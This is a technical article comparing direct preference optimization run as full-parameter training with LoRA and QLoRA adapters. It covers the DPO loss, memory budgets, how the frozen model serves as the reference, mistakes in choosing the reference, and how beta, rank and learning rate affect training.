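# Direct preference optimization with LoRA and QLoRA compared with full-parameter training

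## DPO, LoRA, QLoRA and what a comparison must measure

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. Developers apply it late in training, once the model can follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, safer or closer to what users like. In its original form, DPO updates every weight. For a model with billions of weights, that takes far more memory than an ordinary graphics processor has, so many people freeze the model's weights and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and QLoRA is a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in 4-bit form.

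Adapter training clearly needs less memory than full-parameter training, but it is harder to say whether it gives the same alignment. "The same" could mean that a judge prefers the two models' responses equally often, or that both models have diverged equally far from the starting model. The two methods also need different settings to work well, which makes them harder to compare.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

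A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real pairs are longer. One dialogue dataset from Anthropic contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate replies and a label showing which one a person preferred.

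Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before DPO and trains the model to imitate good example responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT as the stage that establishes instruction-following, on which preference learning builds. A copy of the finished SFT model becomes the policy, which is the model that DPO trains. The original stays frozen as the reference model, and DPO measures how the policy's probabilities have changed relative to it.

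Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the objective of an older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and then trains the policy $\pi$ to earn high scores without moving far from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

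KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Beta sets the price of each unit of that distance.

For any given reward, the problem has an exact solution. A little algebra turns the objective into the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

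$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response, which makes the formula impractical to use directly.

DPO gets around the problem by solving the same equation for the reward:

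$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The remaining ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choice. It puts the probability that people pick response $y_w$ over response $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Fitting the policy to the labels by maximum likelihood then gives a loss for each pair that needs no separate reward model:

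$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The log-ratio gap $\Delta$ is the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses under the policy, minus the same difference under the reference model. It is expressed in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Multiplying it by beta gives the reward margin.

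Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, which are ordinary values for responses about a paragraph long. After some training, the policy gives both −116. The chosen response has gained 4 nats and the rejected one has lost 6, so the difference between their log-probabilities has shifted by 10 nats in favor of the chosen response. At a beta of 0.1, the reward margin is 1, the implied probability of preferring the chosen response is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31, down from $\log 2$, or about 0.69, before training. The 10-nat shift multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 22,000, but at this beta it corresponds to a fairly mild preference in the loss.

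The loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 5 nats and the rejected one's by 15, because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Hugging Face notes that in practice training usually widens the gap by lowering the rejected response's log-probability.

The DPO derivation assumes a policy that can represent any distribution, without reference to the model's weights. No real network can represent every distribution, and an adapter restricts the range further. Full-parameter and adapter training therefore have the same target but may not reach the same result.

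### What LoRA and QLoRA change

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each weight matrix $W$ and learning only a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

For a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The inner dimension $r$ is the rank, and alpha is a constant that sets the scale of the product. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 weights each, so there are 131,072 trainable weights, or 0.8% of the original number, and this count grows in proportion to the rank.

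Most of LoRA's memory saving comes from storing gradients and the optimizer's running averages only for the adapter, whereas full-parameter training stores them for every weight. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for full-parameter training of about 16 GB of memory per billion parameters, or about 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut training memory for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

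$A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero, so $BA$ is zero and the adapter has no effect at first. In DPO, the policy therefore starts out identical to the frozen model, with a gap of zero on every pair. This is also why the model with its adapter switched off can serve as the reference.

Full-parameter training can change a 4096 by 4096 matrix in 4096 independent directions, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter can change it in at most 16. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the changes needed to adapt a pretrained model have a low "intrinsic rank", and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3. They tested tasks such as classification, summarisation and database queries, so whether such a low rank is enough for preference training has to be tested separately.

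An adapter's placement, like its rank, can limit how well it performs. Hu and colleagues attached adapters only to the attention layers, the part of the network that moves information between words. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that this placement does worse than adapting the larger feed-forward layers. An attention-only adapter at rank 256 did worse than a feed-forward one at rank 128, although the two had nearly the same number of parameters. If a LoRA run does worse than full-parameter training, the placement of its adapters may therefore be the reason.

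QLoRA reduces the memory used by the frozen weights, which LoRA leaves unchanged. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights, divides each block by its largest absolute value, and rounds each result to one of 16 levels. The levels are closer together near zero because pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve, with most of them near zero. Storing the scaling constants would add half a bit per weight, but quantizing the constants too reduces this to 0.127 bits. Our 4096 by 4096 matrix shrinks from about 34 MB in 16-bit form to under 9 MB.

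Calculation still happens in 16 bits. Whenever the network uses a matrix, the software expands it from 4-bit form, multiplies, and passes gradients back through it to the adapter, which stays in 16-bit form. With this method, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU, where full fine-tuning needed more than 780 GB of memory.

The QLoRA paper also reported that QLoRA matches full 16-bit fine-tuning. The direct comparison with full fine-tuning used models of up to 3 billion parameters on language-understanding and instruction tasks. For models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, the baseline was 16-bit LoRA, and QLoRA averaged 53.1 on a knowledge test against the baseline's 53.0. All of the chatbot training was supervised, even on datasets that contained human preference labels, and none of it used DPO. The result therefore doesn't cover alignment in general,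 though people often quote it as if it did.

### Alignment strength and drift

The comparison should measure both alignment strength, which is how far training produced the preferred behaviour, and drift, which is how far the policy has moved from the reference. The two tend to rise together, but one method could plausibly achieve stronger alignment with less drift than another. Someone choosing between LoRA and full-parameter training would want to know whether one of them does this.

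The usual tests of alignment strength use a language model as the judge. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and the judge scores each answer out of ten. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model to produce a win rate. Researchers also use reward models, which are cheaper and score each response separately.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong LLM judges agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Judges did much worse on hard questions. In *JudgeBench* (2024), where one response in each pair is objectively correct, a judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.6%, against 50% for guessing. Current judges run on far stronger models, but many published DPO results rely on judges of that generation. The wording of the judge's prompt can also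 change which method wins. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO with summaries from an RLHF model, people picked the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 picked it 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under one that also asked about conciseness. A difference of two or three points between LoRA and full-parameter DPO therefore deserves little weight unless it holds under a different judge.

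Counting a specific target behaviour removes the need for a judge. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, built a dataset in which simulated annotators favoured responses signed with certain kinds of name. Ordinary DPO raised the policy's probability of producing the favoured kind from an even split to 0.96. The behaviour is undesirable, but its frequency very cleanly measures how much the policy learned from its labels.

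The policy's KL divergence from the reference measures drift directly. It can be estimated by sampling responses from the policy and averaging each response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. This difference accumulates over tokens, so a policy that has learned to write longer answers will usually have a larger KL for that reason alone. A comparison should therefore report response length alongside KL.

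Capability tests measure drift indirectly. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems. A lower score after DPO means the policy has lost some ability. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the policy hasn't drifted, since a model can change how it answers and still get the right answer. These tests also can't replace a measure of alignment strength. Of the 65-billion-parameter models that Dettmers and colleagues trained, the one with the best MMLU score, 63.9, reached only 48% of ChatGPT's score on a chatbot test, while another that scored 62.2 on MMLU reached 99%.

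Training logs offer one more number, the reward margin, and it is tempting to use because it costs nothing. But the margin has beta inside it:

| Beta | Margin for a gap of 10 nats | Loss at that gap | Gap behind a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 100 nats |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.31 | 10 nats |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.007 | 2 nats |

Logged margins are scaled by beta, so two runs with identical policies would log margins fifty times apart if one used a beta of 0.01 and the other 0.5. Beta does vary in practice, and Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Dividing each margin by its beta recovers the gap in nats, which one can compare across runs on the same pairs. The gap does not measure drift, because it describes responses in the dataset, while KL describes the responses the policy now writes. Any rise or fall that the chosen and rejected responses share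 also cancels out of the gap.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both methods should start from the same SFT model. Otherwise their reference models differ, which changes what every gap and KL figure means. QLoRA can't meet this condition exactly, because rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the model slightly before training starts. A careful experiment also evaluates the rounded model without adapter training, so that any loss in quality from rounding isn't attributed to the training.

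The runs being compared should use the same preference pairs, number of steps, batch size and model size. The number of steps matters because the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens and never reaches zero, so a longer run will generally keep changing the model. Batch size matters because Thinking Machines found that, in some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever LoRA's rank. Differences in model size are easy to overlook when reading results side by side. The main experiments of Ferrara and colleagues use full-parameter training on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter one, which is fine for testing their method but can't show how the two kinds of training differ.

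The exception is the learning rate, the size of each update step, which a fair comparison must tune separately for each method. Thinking Machines swept the rate for 14 models and found that the best value for LoRA was about ten times the best value for full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends the same ratio for DPO, with rates of $5\times10^{-7}$ for full-parameter training and $5\times10^{-6}$ for LoRA. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people often keep the old rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA. The adapter would then look weak only because its weights had changed too little.

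Errors from a poorly chosen learning rate can be larger than the effects under study. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA at six learning rates and got average accuracies from 61.1% to 77.6%, with the best result in the middle of the range. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 random seeds for each. Full fine-tuning led by 2.1 percentage points at rates fixed in advance. But compared with each method's best rate, the fixed rate lowered validation accuracy by 3.4 points for LoRA and only 0.2 for full fine-tuning, a difference large enough to account for the whole lead.

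Unequal tuning is also common. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate for plain LoRA and nine competing methods, the best scores of all ten were within one or two percent of each other. Unequal tuning can also bias a comparison against full-parameter training. Dettmers and colleagues found that the standard settings for their full fine-tuning baseline were undertuned, and searched for better ones before comparing.

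All of this tuning evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so DPO still needs its own sweep, with the factor of ten as a sensible starting point. The comparison can hold beta fixed, which keeps the training objective the same, or vary it and plot the reward each method achieves at each level of KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues varied it when they compared DPO with RLHF. They made 22 training runs at different settings and recorded reward and KL every 100 steps, reasoning that slightly more reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily an improvement. A similar plot for LoRA and full-parameter DPO would distinguish an adapter that learns the preferences less well from one that follows the same reward-KL curve but has not moved as far along it.

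## Using the model with its adapter switched off as the reference

Full-parameter DPO overwrites the weights it starts from, so the trainer usually keeps a second copy of the original model in memory as the reference. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged underneath the adapter, so the trainer can get the reference by switching the adapter off, without loading a second copy.

Switching the adapter off gives the right reference only if the model underneath is the SFT model. If SFT also used an adapter, the model underneath may be the pretrained one, and the run's objective will then differ from what you would expect from its settings.

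### One training step

The trainer appends each response in a batch of preference pairs to its prompt and runs the model on the resulting sequences with the adapter on. Every adapted layer computes $Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$. The trainer then sums the log-probabilities of each response's tokens, excluding the prompt. It keeps the intermediate results of this pass to compute the gradients.

Next, the trainer switches the adapter off and runs the same batch again. The layers now compute only $Wx$. The trainer needs no gradients from this pass and keeps no intermediate results, so the pass takes time but little extra memory.

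Each pair now has four log-probabilities, which give the log-ratio gap, the reward margin and the loss. Hugging Face's *Training customization* has code for the same sequence, although its example loads a separate reference model and uses a different loss function.

Gradients then flow back through the first pass, passing through the frozen matrices to reach adapters in earlier layers, but the optimizer updates only $A$ and $B$. On the first step only $B$ changes, because the gradient for $A$ has $B$ as a factor and $B$ is still zero. $W$ never changes, so the reference log-probabilities for a given pair stay the same throughout training.

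PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, switches adapters off with a function called *disable_adapter*. It marks every adapter in the model as disabled, then removes the marks after the reference pass. PyTorch gives DPO as the example use. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, works similarly. According to Hugging Face, if a user of version 0.9.4 trained an adapter and supplied no reference model, TRL used the model without its adapter as the reference.

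### The starting loss as a check

A fresh adapter has no effect, so the policy and the reference start out giving every response the same log-probability, and the initial loss on every pair is $-\log\sigma(0) = \ln 2$, or about 0.693. This holds for any beta, rank or dataset, and also for full-parameter DPO, where the reference starts as an exact copy of the policy.

If a run starts anywhere else, the policy and reference differ before training begins. The best way to check for this is to evaluate the model before the first update, which TRL does if the user turns on `eval_on_start`. The training log is less exact because Hugging Face by default averages the loss over ten steps, and the policy changes slightly during them.

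The average loss can be close to 0.693 by coincidence, if some pairs start with positive gaps and others with negative ones. A shift shared by the chosen and rejected responses would not change the loss. It therefore helps to check the logged rewards for the chosen and rejected responses separately, since both should be zero. The logged accuracy may also be zero at this point. This is harmless, because TRL counts a pair as correct only when the chosen response has the higher reward, and at the start the two rewards are tied.

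Passing this check doesn't prove that the reference is the right model. Someone who forgets to load the SFT weights will train a fresh adapter on the pretrained model and also use that model as the reference, and the loss will still start at 0.693. Reading a few of the model's responses before training would reveal this mistake, since a pretrained model usually follows instructions poorly.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

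The share of memory saved by sharing the reference depends on what else the trainer stores. Li and colleagues' rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters corresponds to a common setup with 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. For 7 billion parameters, that comes to 112 GB. A separate reference model would add only its weights, which take 14 GB at 2 bytes each.

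A rank-16 LoRA adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B has about 40 million weights. Hugging Face's adapter library keeps them in 32-bit form by default, so each weight takes 4 bytes, plus 4 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's state, or about 0.6 GB for the whole adapter. The frozen model takes 14 GB in 16-bit form and about 3.6 GB under QLoRA, at 4.127 bits per weight.

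| Method | Model being trained, with gradients and optimizer | Separate reference model | Total with a separate reference | Total without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter DPO | 112 GB | 14 GB | 126 GB | 112 GB |
| LoRA | 14.6 GB | 14 GB | 28.6 GB | 14.6 GB |
| QLoRA | 4.3 GB | 3.6 GB | 7.9 GB | 4.3 GB |

A separate reference accounts for only 11% of the full-parameter total, but almost half of the LoRA and QLoRA totals. Sharing the weights therefore matters most to people already using adapters. One user reported that removing the separate reference had solved a memory problem on Google Colab, in the GitHub discussion *ref_model not needed in Fine_tune_a_Mistral_7b_model_with_DPO.ipynb*, which concerns a notebook for training a 7-billion-parameter model.

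LoRA's total memory of 14.6 GB is about 111 GB below the 126 GB total for full-parameter DPO. Sharing the model's weights with the reference saves only 14 GB of that. The other 97 GB or so comes from having almost no gradients and optimizer values to store.

Real runs need more memory than the table shows, mainly for activations, the intermediate results that the trainer keeps to compute gradients. DPO processes two responses for every pair. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and two sequences of 1,024 tokens, the model's output scores alone take about 0.26 GB per pair in 32-bit form. A batch of eight pairs would need about 2.1 GB for these scores, half the total in the QLoRA row. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, QLoRA uses as little as a quarter of the memory LoRA does. The table gives a ratio of 3.4, and including activations would lower it further because QLoRA doesn't shrink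 them.

TRL also has a default that can cancel much of the saving. If a user gives the trainer a model's name without a number format, the trainer loads the weights in 32-bit form, according to Hugging Face. The frozen 7B model then takes 28 GB, about as much as two 16-bit copies.

### Precomputed reference log-probabilities

Since the reference never changes, the trainer can also compute the reference log-probabilities before training starts. It runs the reference model once over the dataset, stores two numbers per pair, and reads them back during training. For 60,000 pairs, the 120,000 numbers take up less than half a megabyte. Hugging Face offers this as an option in TRL and notes that the trainer then doesn't have to keep the reference model in memory.

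Precomputing the reference log-probabilities reduces the memory needed for full-parameter DPO from 126 GB to 112 GB. In principle the run never needs a second copy of the model, because the policy is identical to the reference before the first update and can be used to compute them. Full-parameter training can therefore avoid the second copy too, although adapters make this automatic.

Precomputing the reference log-probabilities doesn't reduce the memory a LoRA run needs for model weights, but it can save time. If one forward pass takes one unit of time, a LoRA step takes one unit for the policy's forward pass, roughly one for the backward pass, and one for the reference pass. By default, TRL also recomputes intermediate results to save memory, which adds about one more. Over three epochs, TRL's default, that makes 12 units per pair. Precomputing replaces three reference passes with one,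 which cuts the total to 10, or by about a sixth. With a single epoch, the only possible saving comes from running the reference in larger batches.

TRL doesn't support precomputing the reference log probabilities for streamed datasets, because the trainer can't read through them in advance. Precomputing from the wrong reference also gives the same wrong objective as running that reference at every step.

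### When SFT also used an adapter

When GPU memory is limited, people often use LoRA or QLoRA for SFT as well as for DPO. The SFT model then consists of the pretrained weights plus an SFT adapter, and both have to be active in the reference. The TRL 0.9.4 manual describes three ways to do this.

The simplest option is to load the whole model twice, each time with the SFT adapter, then train one copy as the policy and keep the other fixed as the reference. Hugging Face described this as workable but very inefficient. For a 7B model, it takes 28.6 GB with LoRA or 7.9 GB with QLoRA, the larger totals in the table.

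Another way is to merge the SFT adapter into the pretrained weights by adding $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to each $W$, then discard the adapter. DPO then trains a new adapter on the merged model, and switching that adapter off gives the SFT model. This is efficient and simple for 16-bit LoRA.

Merging is more awkward after QLoRA. Hugging Face advised expanding the 4-bit weights to a higher precision before adding the adapter. The merged model is no longer in 4-bit form, so the user must either accept 14 GB of frozen weights instead of 3.6 GB or round the merged model to 4 bits again.

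Rounding the weights to 4 bits again can undo part of the SFT. If the largest weight in a block is 0.1, the closest of the 16 levels are about 0.008 apart. The expanded weights sit exactly on these levels because they came from the 4-bit model. If SFT changed a weight by 0.001 and the block's largest value stayed about the same, rounding would return the weight to its old level. Larger changes would survive, though rounding would exaggerate some of them. The loss would still start at 0.693 because the policy and the reference would share the damaged weights, so a user should test the re-rounded model before starting DPO.

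The remaining option keeps one copy of the pretrained model and loads the SFT adapter onto it twice under different names, such as "train" and "reference". DPO updates only the first. The trainer activates "train" for the policy's pass and "reference" for the reference pass. Hugging Face notes that the inactive adapter stays in memory. For the rank-16 adapter above, it takes up about 0.16 GB. This option requires no merging.

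These arrangements give the same reference, apart from rounding, but they limit changes to the policy differently. After merging, the new adapter's correction to each matrix starts at zero and has rank at most $r$. With two named adapters, DPO starts from the $A$ and $B$ that SFT produced, so both receive gradients from the first step, and the difference between the final adapter and the SFT adapter can have rank up to $2r$. A comparison between LoRA and full-parameter DPO should therefore report how the adapter was initialized as well as its rank.

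By version 1.10 of TRL, Hugging Face had removed the three options from the manual, along with the two settings that named the adapters. If the user supplies no reference model, the documented default is now the "initial policy", meaning the model's state before DPO training starts. Users can either ask for a new adapter or load an existing one and continue training it.

For a new adapter, the initial policy is the frozen model, so switching the adapter off gives the documented reference. For an SFT adapter that DPO continues to train, the initial policy includes the adapter's starting weights. The trainer would need a saved copy of them, since switching the adapter off would also remove the SFT. Mintlify's *PEFT integration*, a third-party version of the TRL manual, describes the reference under adapter training as "the frozen base model". This agrees with the official wording for a new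 adapter but not for a continued one. Anyone who continues an SFT adapter should check the starting loss on their installed version. Merging a 16-bit SFT adapter into the base model before DPO gives the right reference under either description.

### Training against the pretrained model by mistake

The most serious mistake with this method is to keep training the SFT adapter during DPO and switch it off to get the reference. The reference is then the pretrained model without SFT.

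Shamima, in *Exploring DPO's Implicit Reward*, warns of this in the notes to a set of small research models. The project trained a LoRA adapter for SFT on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, merged it, and then trained a new DPO adapter on the merged weights with TRL 0.15.2. According to the notes, if the project had instead loaded the SFT adapter and let TRL disable it to obtain the reference, the reference would have been the raw pretrained model, and every reward figure would have changed without warning. This would have affected the project's main measurement, since it studies DPO's implicit rewards as scores for responses.

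The effect on the loss is easy to write down. Let $\Delta_{\text{SFT}}$ be the log-ratio gap measured against the correct reference, and $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ the gap measured against the pretrained model. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = \Delta_{\text{SFT}} + c, \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

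The offset $c$ is the amount by which SFT had already favoured the chosen response over the rejected one. It is fixed for each pair but differs between pairs.

Suppose the SFT model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, while the pretrained model gives them −150 and −135. SFT raised the chosen response by 30 nats and the rejected one by 25, so $c$ is 5. At a beta of 0.1, the run starts with a reward margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47 on this pair, before DPO has changed anything. The logged rewards start at 3.0 for the chosen response and 2.5 for the rejected one, instead of zero.

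Offsets vary from pair to pair, and the table below uses invented ones to show their effect at a beta of 0.1. The gradient weight, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, determines how strongly each pair influences the policy.

| Offset $c$ | Starting margin | Starting loss | Starting gradient weight | Further change in the gap needed for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct reference) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 10 nats |
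| 5 nats | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 | 5 nats |
| 40 nats | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | none |
| −20 nats | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 | 30 nats |

All pairs start with the same weight when the reference is correct. With the wrong reference, a pair with an offset of 40 nats has so little weight that DPO barely learns from it, while a pair at −20 nats has almost 50 times as much. DPO then learns most from the pairs where SFT happened to favour the rejected response.

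Response length could produce offsets of this size. If SFT raised the average log-probability by 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token response would gain 30 nats and a 200-token response would gain 20. The offset would be 10 nats if the longer response was chosen and −10 if it was rejected. The mistaken run would then give less weight to pairs where the longer response was chosen and more to pairs where the shorter one was, for reasons unrelated to quality.

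Beta also now controls the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, rather than from the SFT model as intended. The ideal solution becomes the pretrained model's distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, which keeps what SFT taught only if the preference labels favor it. An actual run starts at the SFT model and takes a limited number of steps, so it may keep some of that training, even though the loss no longer measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model.

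Raising beta normally keeps the policy closer to the SFT model, but here it makes the error worse because the starting margin is $\beta c$. An offset of 40 nats gives a margin of 0.4 at a beta of 0.01 and 20 at a beta of 0.5, where the pair has practically no gradient left. A sweep over beta with this mistake would also change the size of the error, so little could be learned from it about beta itself.

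The mistake is easy to miss because training can look normal. The gradients still favour the chosen responses, the loss still falls, and the final model may well be better than the SFT model. If the offsets are mostly positive, the logged margins and accuracy will be higher than in a correct run. The loss and rewards at the start of training are the clearest evidence of the mistake.

If a LoRA run made this mistake and a full-parameter run did not, a difference between their results could come from the reference rather than from rank or the number of trainable weights. Similar problems can remain even when the reference is correct. For example, the full-parameter and QLoRA checkpoints of Zephyr, an openly released chat model, start from different SFT models.

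### Quantization, dropout and updated references

Under QLoRA, switching the adapter off gives the SFT model in its 4-bit form. The policy runs on the same 4-bit weights, so rounding affects both passes equally and the gap still starts at zero. A separate 16-bit reference would be closer to the original SFT model, but each pair would then start with a gap caused by rounding, which may be small but is unrelated to preferences. The same problem arises when a 16-bit policy has an 8-bit reference, a memory-saving arrangement for which Hugging Face provides sample code.

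Measuring a QLoRA policy's drift by its KL divergence from its own 4-bit reference also leaves out the change caused by rounding the SFT model. To compare drift under QLoRA and full-parameter DPO, one should therefore measure both policies against the same 16-bit SFT model.

During training, dropout sets a random selection of values inside the network to zero on every pass. In DPO, this would make the two passes differ even with identical weights. Suppose dropout added noise with a standard deviation of 2 nats to each of the four log-probabilities. The gap would have a standard deviation of 4 nats, and at a beta of 0.1 the average starting loss would rise from 0.693 to about 0.71. Noise that averages to zero always raises the expected loss, because the loss curve bends upwards.

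Adapters often have their own dropout, with a rate of 0.05 in TRL's examples. Dropout doesn't change a new adapter's output, which is zero whichever inputs are dropped. Once $B$ is no longer zero, dropout adds noise to the policy's pass but not the reference's. Hugging Face turns dropout off by default in both the policy and the reference for DPO, and people who write their own training loop need to do the same.

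Some versions of DPO update the reference during training. TRL's implementation of this does so every 512 steps by default, setting the new reference to 60% of the current policy's weights plus 40% of the old reference's. A reference made by switching the adapter off can't be updated this way, because its only weights are the frozen ones that the policy also uses, and changing them would change the policy too. TRL therefore doesn't allow the option for adapter training without a separate reference model, and it doesn't allow it with precomputed log-probabilities either.

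Two named adapters come closer to supporting reference updates during training, because the trainer could copy the current policy's adapter over the reference adapter at each update. Copying would work exactly, but a 60–40 mixture of the two adapters would not. Averaging the two $A$ matrices and the two $B$ matrices separately, and then multiplying the averages, gives a different result from averaging the two products $BA$. The correct average can have rank up to $2r$, so an adapter of rank $r$ may be unable to hold it.

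## What theory predicts about beta, rank and learning rate

With the correct reference model, how far DPO moves the policy depends on beta, the learning rate, the number of steps and, for an adapter, its rank and alpha. In the loss, beta determines how wide the gap on a pair must become before that pair loses most of its influence. The optimizer's settings determine whether training gets that far. This is a narrower role for beta than holding the policy near the reference, which is how people often describe it.

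### The gradient and its weight

The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(-u)$, and the chain rule adds a factor of beta:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Only the policy's log-probabilities depend on the trainable weights $\theta$, so the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

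The bracketed term gives the direction that raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The leading beta is the same for every pair throughout training. The gradient weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy comes to favour the chosen response.

At a reward margin of 2, the gradient weight is $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.12, less than a quarter of its starting value. The margin is beta times the gap, so a margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 200 nats at a beta of 0.01.

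| Gap | Weight at beta 0.01 | Weight at beta 0.1 | Weight at beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 nats | 0.495 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 20 nats | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 200 nats | 0.12 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The fading weight is useful, since Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when trained without it. At a very low beta, the weight stays near one half across any gap a run is likely to reach, so DPO comes close to the unweighted version.

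### Why Adam cancels most of beta's constant factor

In plain gradient descent, each step is the learning rate times the gradient, so cutting beta from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the early steps ten times smaller. In LoRA runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that the initial gradients were proportional to beta to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of beta.

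DPO runs normally use Adam or its close variant AdamW, though, and these behave differently. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed dividing a running average of each weight's gradient, $\hat m$, by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient, $\hat v$:

$$\text{change in weight} = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. If beta multiplies every gradient, it multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so it cancels in the division. The small constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, makes the cancellation inexact, but this matters only at extremely low betas. For the 4-billion-parameter model with a rank-16 adapter, Kruzhilov estimated that $\epsilon$ would halve Adam's early steps at a beta of about $6.5\times10^{-7}$. By the same estimate, it would shrink them by less than 0.01% at a beta of 0.01.

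Early in training, every pair has a weight near 0.5, so Adam takes nearly the same steps at any ordinary beta. The differences come later, when the pairs' gaps have spread out. At a beta of 0.1, a pair with a gap of 20 nats has a weight of 0.12. A pair with a gap of −5 nats, on which the policy has moved the wrong way, has a weight of 0.62 and so about five times the influence. At a beta of 0.01, the weights are 0.45 and 0.51, almost equal. Adam rescales the combined gradient and can't remove this ratio between pairs, so beta still affects the result.

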